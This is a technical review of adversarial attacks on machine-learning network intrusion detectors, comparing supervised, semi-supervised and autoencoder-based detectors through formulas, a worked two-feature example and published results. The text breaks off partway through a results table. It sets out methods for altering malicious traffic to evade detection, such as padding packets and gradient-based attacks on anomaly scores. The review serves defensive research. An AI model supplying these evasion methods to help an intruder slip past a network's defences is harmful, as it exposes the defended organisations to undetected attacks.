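# Adversarial attacks on neural-network intrusion detection: supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised detectors compared

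## How intrusion detectors learn, and how they can be attacked

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when some of it looks malicious. Organisations commonly place one at the edge of their network, where the border router forwards incoming traffic to it. Older systems use rules that experts write by hand. Many newer ones use a deep neural network, a function with many weights that a training procedure adjusts using example traffic.

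Developers train neural-network intrusion detectors in three ways. They can label every example of traffic as benign or malicious, label a few examples and add a large amount of unlabelled traffic, or use only traffic they presume benign and have the detector raise an alarm on whatever departs from it. An attacker can try to fool any of these detectors by altering malicious traffic until it passes or by getting chosen traffic into the training data. It is not obvious which training method leaves a detector most exposed. A classifier trained on attacks may depend on details that an attacker can easily change. A detector trained only on benign traffic does not learn those details, but it has to tolerate a good deal of unusual, harmless traffic, and an attacker can exploit this by keeping malicious traffic within the same limits.

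### From packets to an alarm

Computers exchange data in packets, each with a header (addresses, port numbers, protocol flags) and usually a payload. Detection begins when a capture program copies packets from the network and a parser reads them. The first generation of systems inspected payloads. Because this takes a lot of computing power and fails on encrypted traffic, many later systems analyse summary figures about the traffic instead (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2022, *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*).

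A feature extractor computes these figures, or features, and passes them to the model as a fixed-length list of numbers. In *Towards Evaluation of NIDSs in Adversarial Setting*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2019) distinguish detectors by what each list describes. In a flow-based detector, it describes a whole conversation between two endpoints, including how long the flow lasted, how many packets went each way, how many bytes they carried, and how long the connection was idle. A packet-based detector produces a list and a score for every packet, although the features may draw on earlier packets.

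Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018) designed Kitsune, a packet-based detector, to run on cheap routers. For each arriving packet, it computes 115 features, including the number of packets the sender has recently sent, their average size, and the variation in the delays between them. It computes every statistic over five time spans, from the last 100 milliseconds to the last minute, and gives older packets exponentially less weight. This context matters because a single connection request looks the same whether it opens an ordinary session or belongs to a flood of millions.

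The model turns the features into a score, and the detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms. Every detector described below has this trade-off. To evade detection, an attacker has to bring the score below the threshold.

A signature-based NIDS compares traffic with stored descriptions of known attacks rather than learning a model. Mirsky and colleagues, for example, loaded 13,465 such rules into the open-source system Suricata as a baseline. A signature-based system raises few false alarms, but Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues note in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) that it misses new attacks and needs constant updating.

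### Three ways of learning

Training adjusts the model's weights to minimize a loss, a number that measures error on the training data. The choice of loss determines what the detector's score means.

A supervised detector is a classifier. For each flow *i* it outputs a probability *pᵢ* that the flow is malicious, and the label *yᵢ* is 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. The usual loss is the binary cross-entropy:

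L = −(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

Only one of the two terms applies to each flow. A malicious flow adds about 0.1 to the sum if its predicted probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 if it is 0.01, so confident mistakes add the most. After training, the detector raises an alarm when *p* exceeds a cut-off, often 0.5. Fernández and Xu (2019) trained a network with three hidden layers of 64 units this way in *A Case Study on Using Deep Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*. Without IP addresses among its features, the network caught 96.8% of the malicious flows in the public dataset CIC-IDS2017 and raised false alarms on 0.5% of the benign ones.

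An unsupervised detector needs a different loss, because it has no labels to fit. The most common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input *x* through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it as *x̂*. Training minimises the reconstruction error, which Mirsky and colleagues measure as the root mean squared error over the *n* features:

s(x) = √[ (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² ]

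The narrow layer prevents the network from copying its input, so the network has to encode regularities in the training traffic, such as features that rise and fall together. Traffic without those regularities tends to be reconstructed poorly. The same reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold.

Fernández and Xu also trained an autoencoder on the benign flows of CIC-IDS2017. With a reconstruction-error threshold of 0.03, it raised only 89 false alarms, a rate of 0.013%, but missed 76.7% of the malicious flows. Their classifier did far better, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because the autoencoder was not given port numbers and would have caught more with a lower threshold. Even so, the result shows a difficulty with the method, which is that plenty of malicious flows resemble the benign training data in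 the features the model uses and so have low reconstruction error.

A semi-supervised detector is again a classifier, with the same decision rule, but most of its training data has no labels. The model guesses labels for the unlabelled traffic and trains on its own guesses, which the literature calls pseudo-labels. In the simplest form the loss has two parts:

L = L_labelled + λ L_pseudo

Both parts of the loss are cross-entropies, and λ sets how much the guesses count. Chattopadhyay, Reti and Schotten (2026), in *Robust Semi-Supervised Temporal Intrusion Detection for Adversarial Cloud Networks*, set λ at 0.5 and use only confident guesses. A sample gets the pseudo-label "malicious" if its predicted probability of being an attack is at least 0.95, and "benign" if that probability is at most 0.05. Samples in between get no pseudo-label. They also add two terms to the loss. One penalises the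 model for changing its prediction when small disturbances alter the input, and the other penalises abrupt changes over time in its internal representation of traffic that appears reliably benign. Any such scheme risks training the model on its own confident mistakes, which makes it more confident in them.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared all three kinds of learner on CIC-IDS2017, with labels on 10% of the training data. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious sample scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Three supervised networks reached 0.921 to 0.941, an autoencoder 0.861, four existing semi-supervised methods 0.952 to 0.965, and their own semi-supervised method 0.973. The autoencoder therefore did worse than the others even without an adversarial attack, as it did for Fernández and Xu.

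In this literature, "semi-supervised" can also mean learning from normal examples. Nixon, Sedky and Hassan (2020) call autoencoders a type of semi-supervised network, and *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) uses "semi-supervised anomaly detection" in this sense. The usage has some logic, because someone has to vouch that the training data is normal, which amounts to labelling it. But *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* calls the same arrangement "unsupervised".

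A detector called unsupervised can still depend on assumptions about its training data. Mirsky and colleagues call Kitsune unsupervised because its training uses no labels, yet they also state that its model must train on traffic free of attacks. A newly installed Kitsune treats all traffic as benign until its training period ends, and its designers acknowledge that an intruder already on the network may escape detection. From here on, "unsupervised" and "anomaly-based" refer to detectors trained without attack labels on traffic presumed benign, whatever their designers call them, and "semi-supervised" refers to detectors trained on a few labelled flows and many unlabelled ones.

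### Kitsune, DAGMM and the BiGAN detector

KitNET, the model inside Kitsune, is a collection of small autoencoders. At the start of training, Kitsune measures how strongly its 115 features correlate and groups the correlated ones together. The operator sets the maximum group size; Mirsky and colleagues tested 1 and 10. Each group gets its own three-layer autoencoder, with a middle layer three-quarters as wide as its input. For every packet, each small autoencoder produces one reconstruction error.

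These errors go to a final autoencoder, the output layer, which learns how they normally vary together. If the errors of two groups usually rise and fall together but one rises alone, the output layer will reconstruct the combination badly, even when neither error is unusual by itself. The output layer's reconstruction error is the packet's anomaly score. KitNET trains on each packet once and then discards it, which keeps memory use low enough for a simple router.

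Kitsune's basic rule is to raise an alarm when the score is at least φβ, where φ is the highest score that occurred during training and β is a sensitivity factor. *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security* (Clements, Yang and colleagues, 2019) points out that keeping β at 1 or above ensures that Kitsune counts all of its training traffic as benign. It also means that a single strange packet during training can raise the threshold. As an alternative, Mirsky and colleagues mention fitting a statistical distribution to the training scores and raising an alarm on very improbable ones.

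Before a feature enters an autoencoder, KitNET rescales it so that the smallest value from training becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. These limits stay fixed after training. The autoencoders can output only values between 0 and 1, so they cannot reconstruct a feature at twice its training maximum, and its error is large however well the model has learned. An attacker therefore does better to keep each feature within its training range.

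DAGMM, introduced in *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, compresses a flow with an autoencoder and combines the compressed code with the reconstruction error. A second network helps model these combined values as a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters. The flow's score, called its "energy", is high when the flow is improbable under that mixture.

*Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection* (Zenati, Foo and colleagues, 2018) presents a BiGAN detector with an encoder that turns a flow into a code, a generator that turns codes back into flows, and a discriminator trained to tell real pairs of flow and code from generated ones. In the paper's experiments, the anomaly score is 0.9 times the reconstruction error plus 0.1 times a discriminator term that is larger when the flow does not resemble the training data. A later version, ALAD, adds two more discriminators.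 *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) studies six detectors, including ALAD and DAGMM.

The published accuracy of these three systems should be discounted somewhat. Mirsky and colleagues report Kitsune's detection rate at thresholds set on the test traffic itself to give either no false alarms or one per thousand benign packets. This shows how well the scores separate attacks from benign traffic, but an operator has to choose the threshold beforehand and may do worse. Zenati and colleagues report an F1 score (a combination of the share of attacks caught and the share of alarms that are correct) of 0.937 on the old KDD Cup 1999 dataset, the same as DAGMM's. Attacks outnumber benign records in that dataset, so they followed earlier work in training the models on attack records and treating benign traffic as the anomaly. A good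 result on that task is weak evidence of how well a detector would work on a real network, where it has to model benign traffic.

### What an attacker can change, and what an attacker knows

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters malicious traffic so that a trained detector classifies it as benign. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds chosen samples to the training data or changes samples already there, for instance by flipping their labels. Clements and colleagues also distinguish attacks by purpose. Most attackers want malicious traffic to go unnoticed, but some may want benign traffic to set off alarms, so that the system becomes useless to its operators.

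How hard it is to poison a detector depends on where its training data comes from. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an organisation that trains its own classifier on its regular traffic, which it treats as benign, and on malicious traffic that it generates or buys. An attacker would need access to the stored data to flip its labels. Kitsune trains on whatever crosses the network during its training period, so anyone who can send packets then can add to its training data. In a semi-supervised detector, an attacker can target the unlabelled pool. Attack traffic can also get into any of these training sets by accident, and "contamination" covers both deliberate and accidental cases.

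Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the detector. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate which changes to the input will lower the detector's score. A grey-box attacker knows part of the model, perhaps some of the features or the type of algorithm. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's internals but can train a substitute and hope that inputs that fool it will also fool the real detector.

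Much of the literature assumes that a black-box attacker can submit traffic to the detector and read its verdict as often as needed. Apruzzese and colleagues object that a NIDS is among the best-protected machines in a network and sends its alarms to the defenders, so an intruder would rarely see the verdicts and might be noticed while collecting them. A "black-box" attack that needs thousands of verdicts may therefore be harder to carry out than one that needs only a guess at the feature set. They are just as doubtful that an attacker would know everything about the detector, since even an organisation that buys a commercial product may not know its features or model. Kitsune's source code is public, but its trained weights depend on local traffic, which an attacker outside the network would have to obtain or imitate to reproduce them.

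Attacks also differ in what the attacker edits. A feature-space attack changes the numbers that enter the model. A traffic-space attack changes the packets, and the feature extractor then computes new numbers from them. Editing numbers is easier for the researcher, but the result may not match any possible traffic. Hashemi and colleagues give the example of the average gap between packets, which equals the flow's duration divided by one less than the number of packets. A flow of 11 packets that lasts 5 seconds has an average gap of half a second. If an attack algorithm changes the gap to 2 seconds but leaves the duration and packet count unchanged, no sequence of packets can match the result. Many features also depend on the victim's replies, which the attacker does not control.

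Real traffic must also obey the network protocol and still carry out the attack. A port scan, for example, must still scan ports. Within those limits, an attacker can delay packets, split them into smaller ones or insert decoys. Clements and colleagues, by contrast, separated KitNET from the rest of Kitsune and edited its rescaled inputs directly. They acknowledge that a real attacker would first have to get through the feature extractor, but argue that someone who understood it could craft suitable traffic. Feature-space experiments like theirs measure how fragile the model is, but only experiments with packets can show whether an intruder could exploit that fragility.

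### Measures and datasets

Two rates describe a detector's performance at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of malicious traffic that sets off an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of benign traffic that does. Even a small false positive rate can be unworkable. A camera in the Kitsune test network sends roughly 300 packets a second, so a rate of one in a thousand would mean a false alarm every three or four seconds from that camera alone.

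AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all possible thresholds. A value of 1 means that every malicious sample scores above every benign one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC can stay high even when an attacker evades detection, because malicious traffic that scores just below the alarm threshold may still score above nearly all benign traffic.

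The evasion rate measures such an attack directly, as the share of previously detected malicious traffic that goes undetected afterwards. It can also mislead when the detectors differ in quality. Suppose one detector catches 990 of 1,000 malicious flows and an attack hides half of those, while another catches only 233, about what Fernández and Xu's autoencoder would manage, and the attack hides a tenth. The evasion rates are 50% and 10%, but the first detector still catches 495 flows under attack, while the second catches about 210. A comparison of supervised and unsupervised detectors therefore needs both the evasion rate and the detection rate before the attack.

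Most experiments use a handful of public datasets, all with faults that bear on the results.

NSL-KDD is a cleaned selection of 148,517 records from KDD Cup 1999, which is based on traffic simulated in 1998. Fernández and Xu reject the 1999 data as outdated. The traffic in NSL-KDD is just as old and does not resemble modern network traffic or attacks.

CIC-IDS2017 is newer and much larger, with 2.83 million flows recorded over five days on a test network, 19.7% of them malicious. By Fernández and Xu's count, one type of denial-of-service attack, one port scan and one distributed denial-of-service attack make up 93% of the malicious flows, while infiltration accounts for only 36 flows, SQL injection for 21 and the Heartbleed exploit for 11. A detector could miss all of these rare attacks with no visible effect on its overall detection rate.

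The dataset also has labelling errors, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues left out parts of the web-attack and infiltration days. They also removed duplicate and inconsistent records. They dropped addresses, ports and timestamps because a model can learn which machines launched the attacks in the test network instead of what an attack looks like. In Fernández and Xu's results, including IP addresses among the features raised their classifier's detection rate from 96.8% to 99.9%.

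Some doubts about the data remain even after cleaning. Chattopadhyay and colleagues train on data from Monday and Tuesday and report that 18.5% of their training samples are attacks. Fernández and Xu count 13,835 attack flows among the 975,827 from those two days, or 1.4%, all of them password guessing. Chattopadhyay and colleagues group flows into overlapping windows of 20, which may account for some of the difference, but the proportions are hard to reconcile.

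UNSW-NB15, which the University of New South Wales released in 2015, mixes attack and background traffic that a commercial generator produced in a laboratory. Researchers often use it as a second test, and results from other datasets carry over to it poorly. The best supervised neural network in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' comparison scored an AUROC of 0.941 on CIC-IDS2017, the dataset it was trained on, and 0.765 on UNSW-NB15. Nobody had altered the traffic to fool the detector, so the size of the drop suggests that such models learn a good deal about the particular network where their training data was recorded.

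The Kitsune captures consist of packets instead of finished flow records, which makes them useful for traffic-space attacks. Mirsky and colleagues recorded eight attacks on a network of surveillance cameras, including scans, floods and interception of the video stream, and a ninth, the Mirai botnet, on a Wi-Fi network of household devices and PCs. They report training on the first million packets of each capture, though the Mirai capture has only 764,137. The training periods last between 8 and 52 minutes. That may be long enough to learn what is normal for cameras, which send much the same traffic all day. Traffic on an office network changes with the hour and the day of the week, so an anomaly detector there would need to accept a far wider range of traffic as normal, which would make it easier for an attacker to go undetected.

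## What the mathematics says an attacker must do

An attacker can usually bring a detector's score below the threshold in many ways, but most of them would spoil the attack or take too much effort. Researchers therefore treat evasion as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the change that takes the least effort while still evading the detector and keeping the attack intact. The problem takes nearly the same form for a classifier as for an autoencoder, so the two can be compared directly.

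### The smallest change that evades

Let *x* be the features of a malicious flow and *δ* the change the attacker makes to them. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, state the problem for image classifiers. Adapted to intrusion detection, it reads:

minimise D(x, x + δ) subject to g(x + δ) ≤ T and x + δ ∈ A

Here *D* measures the size of the change, *g* is the detector's score, *T* is the threshold and *A* is the set of inputs the attacker can actually produce. For a supervised or semi-supervised classifier, *g* is the predicted probability *p*, and for an autoencoder it is the reconstruction error *s*. Pseudo-labels don't change this, because only an attacker who can tamper with the training data can exploit them.

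In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) fix the largest distance the attacker may move and look for the lowest score within it, rather than the shortest distance that crosses the boundary. They do this because a defender can catch an input that only just crosses the boundary by adjusting the threshold slightly, so a sensible attacker goes further than necessary.

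The choice of *D* needs more thought for traffic than for images. With an image, distance stands for what a person would notice. Nobody looks at flow records in that way, so distance has to stand for the attacker's effort. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, give each feature its own cost *cᵢ* per unit of change, and in the simplest case add the costs up:

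cost = Σ cᵢ |δᵢ|

A feature that the attacker can change freely has zero cost, and one that must stay fixed has infinite cost. Features computed from the victim's replies would often have infinite cost. Biggio and colleagues also allow for features that can only increase. Such features are common in network traffic, because an attacker can pad packets or add decoys but may not be able to remove data that the exploit needs.

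### Attacks that follow the gradient

A neural network has too many inputs for an attacker to try every combination of changes. The attacker can instead use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each feature increases. Training uses backpropagation to compute gradients for adjusting the weights, and an attacker can use the same procedure to decide how to adjust the input.

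The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

*J* is the training loss, *y* is the true label and *ε* is the step size. For a malicious flow, increasing the loss means lowering the predicted probability of an attack. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every feature with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly *ε*.

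Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small steps can do so much damage. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of *n* features, with weights of average size *m*. Moving every feature by *ε* in the worst direction shifts the sum by *εmn*, which grows with the number of features. With 115 features, as in Kitsune, and weights of average size 0.5, changing each feature by only 0.01 shifts the sum by 0.575. For logistic regression, which converts one weighted sum into a probability, no other change within the same limit does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they moved each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

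A deep network is only roughly linear, and over a large step the gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore take many small steps of size *α* and recompute the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip { xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, y)) }

Clipping pulls back any feature that has moved more than *ε* from its original value or left its valid range. On photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255, the iterated attack did better than the single step when *ε* was below 48. Above that, the single step caught up, largely because it added so much noise that people could not recognise the pictures either.

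Both methods limit how much any one feature can change, but they tend to alter nearly all the features. Three other well-known attacks measure the change differently.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) presents the saliency-map attack, which aims to change as few features as possible. The attack computes how strongly each feature affects each of the network's outputs, then changes the feature or pair of features that does most to raise the desired output and lower the others. It repeats this until the network gives the wrong answer or the number of changes reaches a limit. On handwritten digits, it succeeded 97.1% of the time while altering 4.02% of the input features on average. Because it chooses features greedily, it may not find the smallest set of changes that would work.

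The best-known attack of Carlini and Wagner minimises squared distance. Since an optimiser has trouble with a strict condition such as "the detector must call this benign", they replace it with a penalty:

minimise Σ δᵢ² + c · f(x + δ)

The function *f* is positive while the network still gives the right answer and falls to zero or below once the attack succeeds. The constant *c* sets the weight given to success relative to keeping the change small, and the attack searches for the smallest *c* that lets it succeed. They build *f* from the logits, the raw outputs that the network later converts to probabilities, because a confident network's probabilities barely respond to small changes in the input. For a loss based on probabilities, they measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example. An attack that uses such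 a loss may fail only because the gradient is too small to guide it, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, add the absolute distance to the same objective, which gives the elastic-net attack:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β Σ |δᵢ| + Σ δᵢ²

Setting *β* to zero gives the Carlini-Wagner attack. (This *β* is unrelated to Kitsune's sensitivity factor.) The absolute term favours changes to a few features. Moving one feature by 1 and moving ten features by 0.1 each have the same absolute distance, but the squared distances are 1 and 0.1, so an attack that minimises squared distance alone will make small changes to many features. The elastic-net algorithm also resets a feature to its original value at any step where the feature has moved by *β* or less.

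Clements and colleagues attacked KitNET with the single-step, saliency-map, Carlini-Wagner and elastic-net methods. They suggest that the number of altered features is the most suitable measure for network traffic. That is reasonable if the attacker can set features one at a time, but less convincing for features that depend on each other, since a single extra packet can change the packet count, byte count and average delay at once.

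### Why the same attacks work on an anomaly score

These methods need only a number to reduce and a gradient that shows how to reduce it, so the network doesn't have to be a classifier. Biggio and colleagues state that their method applies to any classifier whose score is differentiable, meaning that it has a gradient at almost every point. Papernot and colleagues say that theirs extends to unsupervised networks, though they tested only classifiers.

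Reconstruction error meets this condition. With *r* = *x* − *x̂* for the difference between the input and its copy, the gradient of the squared error is:

∇ₓ ‖r‖² = 2 (r − Jᵀ r)

In this formula, *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the copy with respect to the input. The first term reflects the fact that moving the input towards its current copy reduces the error. The second corrects for the copy moving as well. Backpropagation computes both, and the iterated attack then needs only a change of sign, because the attacker now wants to lower the score:

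xₖ₊₁ = Clip { xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓ s(xₖ)) }

KitNET's two layers of autoencoders do not prevent a gradient-based attack, because the gradient passes through the output layer into the small autoencoders. The designs of DAGMM and the BiGAN detector do not prevent one either, because their scores also come from differentiable operations.

Ready-made attack software is usually written for classifiers with one output per class, so Clements and colleagues added a final layer to KitNET. One output can be the anomaly score *S*, standing for "malicious", and the other 2*T* − *S*, standing for "benign", where *T* is the detection threshold. The malicious output is larger exactly when *S* exceeds *T*, so the added layer changes none of the detector's decisions. (Their paper prints the two labels the other way round, which would make high scores benign.)

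The gradient of an anomaly score may be easier for an attacker to follow than the gradient of a probability. A confident classifier's probability flattens out near 1, a problem Carlini and Wagner avoided by using logits. Reconstruction error has no such upper limit, and when the autoencoder reconstructs traffic poorly, the gradient will often give a clear direction for reducing the error.

Hiding the gradient is not a complete defence either. Nelson and colleagues studied detectors for which either the accepted or the rejected inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. These include linear classifiers and several simple anomaly detectors, such as those that accept everything within a sphere. They proved that an attacker who sees only the detector's verdicts can find an evading input that requires nearly the smallest possible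 change, measured as the weighted sum of absolute changes to the features. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the number of features. The result holds whichever side is convex, so it gives neither kind of learner an advantage in principle. It assumes that the attacker can submit any list of features and see the verdict, which an intruder facing a real NIDS can rarely do. Deep networks also generally fall outside this family of detectors.

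### The case that anomaly detectors should be harder to evade

A classifier learns a boundary between known attacks and benign traffic. It also labels inputs unlike any in its training data, although it has learned little about them. Biggio and colleagues point out that a classifier's score estimates how likely an input is to belong to a class and ignores how likely the input is to occur at all. Large regions with no training data can therefore fall on the benign side of the boundary. An attacker only has to move away from the known attacks, and the resulting traffic need not resemble anything a legitimate user would send.

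A good anomaly detector accepts only what looks like its benign training traffic, so an attacker has to imitate that traffic. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) argues that this can be impossible, because malicious packets must still carry a working exploit and some features may be fixed. The paper therefore recommends that classifiers also enclose the legitimate data tightly. Biggio and Corona, in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, apply this idea by combining ordinary classifiers with models of a single class. They report better security without a significant loss of accuracy, but they tested on spam and malware, where the attacker faces different constraints.

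Another advantage of linear autoencoders is that small changes to many features do not add up as they do in a weighted sum. A fully trained linear autoencoder projects its input onto a flat surface through the benign data, and its reconstruction error is the distance to that surface. If no feature changes by more than *ε*, the root mean squared error cannot change by more than *ε*, however many features there are. An attack that scores 0.30 against a threshold of 0.07 must therefore change at least one feature by at least 0.23 to evade detection. A nonlinear autoencoder offers no such guarantee, because its reconstruction may change sharply when its input changes slightly.

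Imitation is also something an attacker can plan for. Biggio and colleagues found that gradient descent against a classifier can get stuck in empty regions, where the attacker cannot be sure of the score. They added a term to the objective that rewards closeness to known benign samples:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over *n* benign samples *xᵢ*. The function *k* is large when *x* is close to a sample, *h* sets what distance counts as close, and *λ* sets the weight of the term. Including the term usually requires larger changes to the malicious input but makes success more likely. An attacker who already uses the term against classifiers, and who has some benign traffic to copy, is partly prepared for an anomaly detector.

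### Why a low reconstruction error does not prove that traffic is normal

The argument for anomaly detectors assumes that only inputs resembling the training data have low scores. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that this is false for linear autoencoders. Their proof starts with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the *d* directions along which the data varies most and describes each point by its position along them. If the columns of the matrix *V* are those directions, the reconstruction of a centred data point *x*, written as a row, is:

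x̂ = x V Vᵀ

Now take any point of the form *a* = *c*Vᵀ, where *c* is a list of *d* numbers. The directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so VᵀV is the identity matrix, and

a V Vᵀ = c Vᵀ V Vᵀ = c Vᵀ = a

The reconstruction error is zero. The proof does not limit the size of *c*, so *a* can be arbitrarily far from the training data. The proof also applies to a linear autoencoder trained to its optimum, because it uses the same directions. The underlying problem is that training reduces error on benign data but does not ensure high error elsewhere.

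Bouman and Heskes rely mainly on experiments for nonlinear autoencoders, the kind used in practice. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Beyond the edge of the training data, these units may stop switching on or off, and the network then behaves like a linear one. On small two-dimensional datasets, ReLU autoencoders reconstructed some areas well outside the data almost perfectly, in one case with lower error than in much of the area where the normal data lay. Autoencoders with sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both extremes, did better. They enclosed a single cluster of data well, but with two clusters they also had low error in a band of empty space between them.

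Bouman and Heskes ran a larger test on images of handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7, searched its two-dimensional code for points with low error, and generated an image that resembled none of the three. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for a training image was 8.47. With an autoencoder trained on 0 and 1, they found a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for a training image was 1.61. In both cases, any error threshold high enough to accept the training images would also have accepted the generated image.

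These results show that the failure is possible but give little indication of how often it would help an intruder. It occurred in only some of the trained networks, depending on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and some low-error regions appeared and vanished from one round of training to the next. The experiments did not test network traffic. The researchers could also choose any image with a low error, whereas an intruder needs a low-error point that still corresponds to a working attack.

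KitNET's output range is limited, so the more plausible danger is a gap inside the training range, for example between the traffic of two very different kinds of device. DAGMM's score also depends on how unusual the compressed code is, which should help it catch some distant points that an autoencoder copies well. Bouman and Heskes doubt that this is always enough, because their experiments suggest that an anomaly's code can be close to those of normal data.

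### Two features, two detectors

A small example shows both arguments at work. Suppose a detector uses two rescaled features, the number of packets in a flow (*x₁*) and the number of bytes (*x₂*). In benign traffic they rise together, so the data lies near the line *x₂* = *x₁*. A linear autoencoder with a single number as its code replaces both features with their average, and its error, measured here as plain distance, is:

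s = |x₁ − x₂| / √2

The autoencoder raises an alarm when its reconstruction error *s* exceeds 0.1. A classifier trained on the same benign traffic and some high-volume attacks raises an alarm when *x₁* + *x₂* exceeds 1. The attack is a flow of many small packets at (0.9, 0.3). Both detectors catch it, because the sum is 1.2 and the autoencoder's copy, (0.6, 0.6), is 0.42 away from the original.

If the attacker can change both features freely, the smallest change that evades the classifier reduces both equally and has length 0.2/√2, or about 0.14. The smallest change that evades the autoencoder moves straight towards the line and has length 0.42 − 0.10, or 0.32. Evading the autoencoder therefore takes a change more than twice as large, as expected from the argument about imitation.

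Now suppose the attack needs every one of its packets, but the attacker can pad them with extra bytes. Only *x₂* can change, and it can only go up. The autoencoder stops raising an alarm once *x₂* reaches 0.9 − 0.1√2, or 0.76. The classifier never stops, because padding only increases the sum. Other restrictions give other results:

| What the attacker can do | Change needed to evade the classifier | Change needed to evade the autoencoder |
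|---|---|---|
| Change both features freely | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Only raise *x₂* (pad packets) | impossible | 0.46 |
| Only lower *x₂* (send fewer bytes) | 0.20 | impossible |
| Only lower *x₁* (send fewer packets) | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Only raise *x₁* (send more packets) | impossible | impossible |

The padded flow also shows how detection by reconstruction error can fail away from the training data. Suppose all the benign traffic lay on the line segment between (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The original attack was 0.45 from the nearest benign point, and the padded one at (0.9, 0.76) is 0.48 away. The padded flow evades the anomaly detector despite being slightly further from the training data, because the autoencoder measures distance to the whole line rather than to the segment benign traffic occupied.

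Even when the attacker can change features freely, the gap between the classifier and the autoencoder depends on how change is measured. If the measure is the largest change to any one feature, evading the classifier takes 0.10 and evading the autoencoder takes 0.23. The two are equally vulnerable when the measure is the number of features changed, because altering one feature is enough to evade either.

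Which of the two kinds of detector is easier to evade therefore depends on where the attack lies relative to each boundary, which features the attacker can change, and in which direction. An experiment that lets the attacker change every feature freely corresponds to the first row of the table, and its ranking of the detectors may be reversed for an intruder who can only pad packets.

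## Experiments that edit the inputs of supervised detectors

Some of the earliest attacks on learned intrusion detectors applied methods from image recognition to NSL-KDD records. In 2017, Rigaki tested decision trees, random forests, a support vector machine and a vote among several models against the fast gradient sign and saliency-map attacks. The vote did not reliably withstand the attacks better than single models, according to Alatawi (2026) in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*. In 2018, Wang evaded a fully connected neural network with four sets of white-box attacks, according to Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*. Supervised detectors could evidently fail in the same way as image classifiers, but it was less clear how much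 an intruder could do without the model's weights or free control of every feature.

### Attacks that see only the verdict

Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker neither. Their framework, TIKI-TAKA, uses CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a successor to CIC-IDS2017 with 16.8 million flows, 16.3% of them malicious. They trained three networks on 65 features per flow. The first was fully connected, with three hidden layers. The second was convolutional, with ten layers of filters that each cover a few neighbouring features. The third passed the output of five convolutional layers to an LSTM, a type of network designed for sequences. When classifying flows as benign or malicious, all three reached 98.7% accuracy and detected about 95% of the malicious flows.

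The attacker submits a flow, learns only whether the detector classified it as benign or malicious, and adjusts the flow accordingly. The attacker may change only 22 features, which describe the gaps between packets in each direction, active and idle times, and the bytes and packets in a flow's opening window and sub-flows. Each feature may change by at most 20%, and the statistics for each quantity must stay consistent, with the mean plus or minus the standard deviation between the minimum and the maximum. An altered flow that breaks these rules counts as a failure.

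Zhang and colleagues ran five attacks on 50,000 malicious flows. The table gives the success rates in the two-class task and the number of queries per successful attempt, averaged over the three networks.

| Attack | How it searches | Fully connected | Convolutional | With LSTM | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Adds noise until the verdict changes, then restores features one by one | 35.7% | 21.9% | 35.2% | 357 |
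| Opt-Attack | Looks for the direction with the shortest distance to the boundary | 34.1% | 20.7% | 23.6% | 9,496 |
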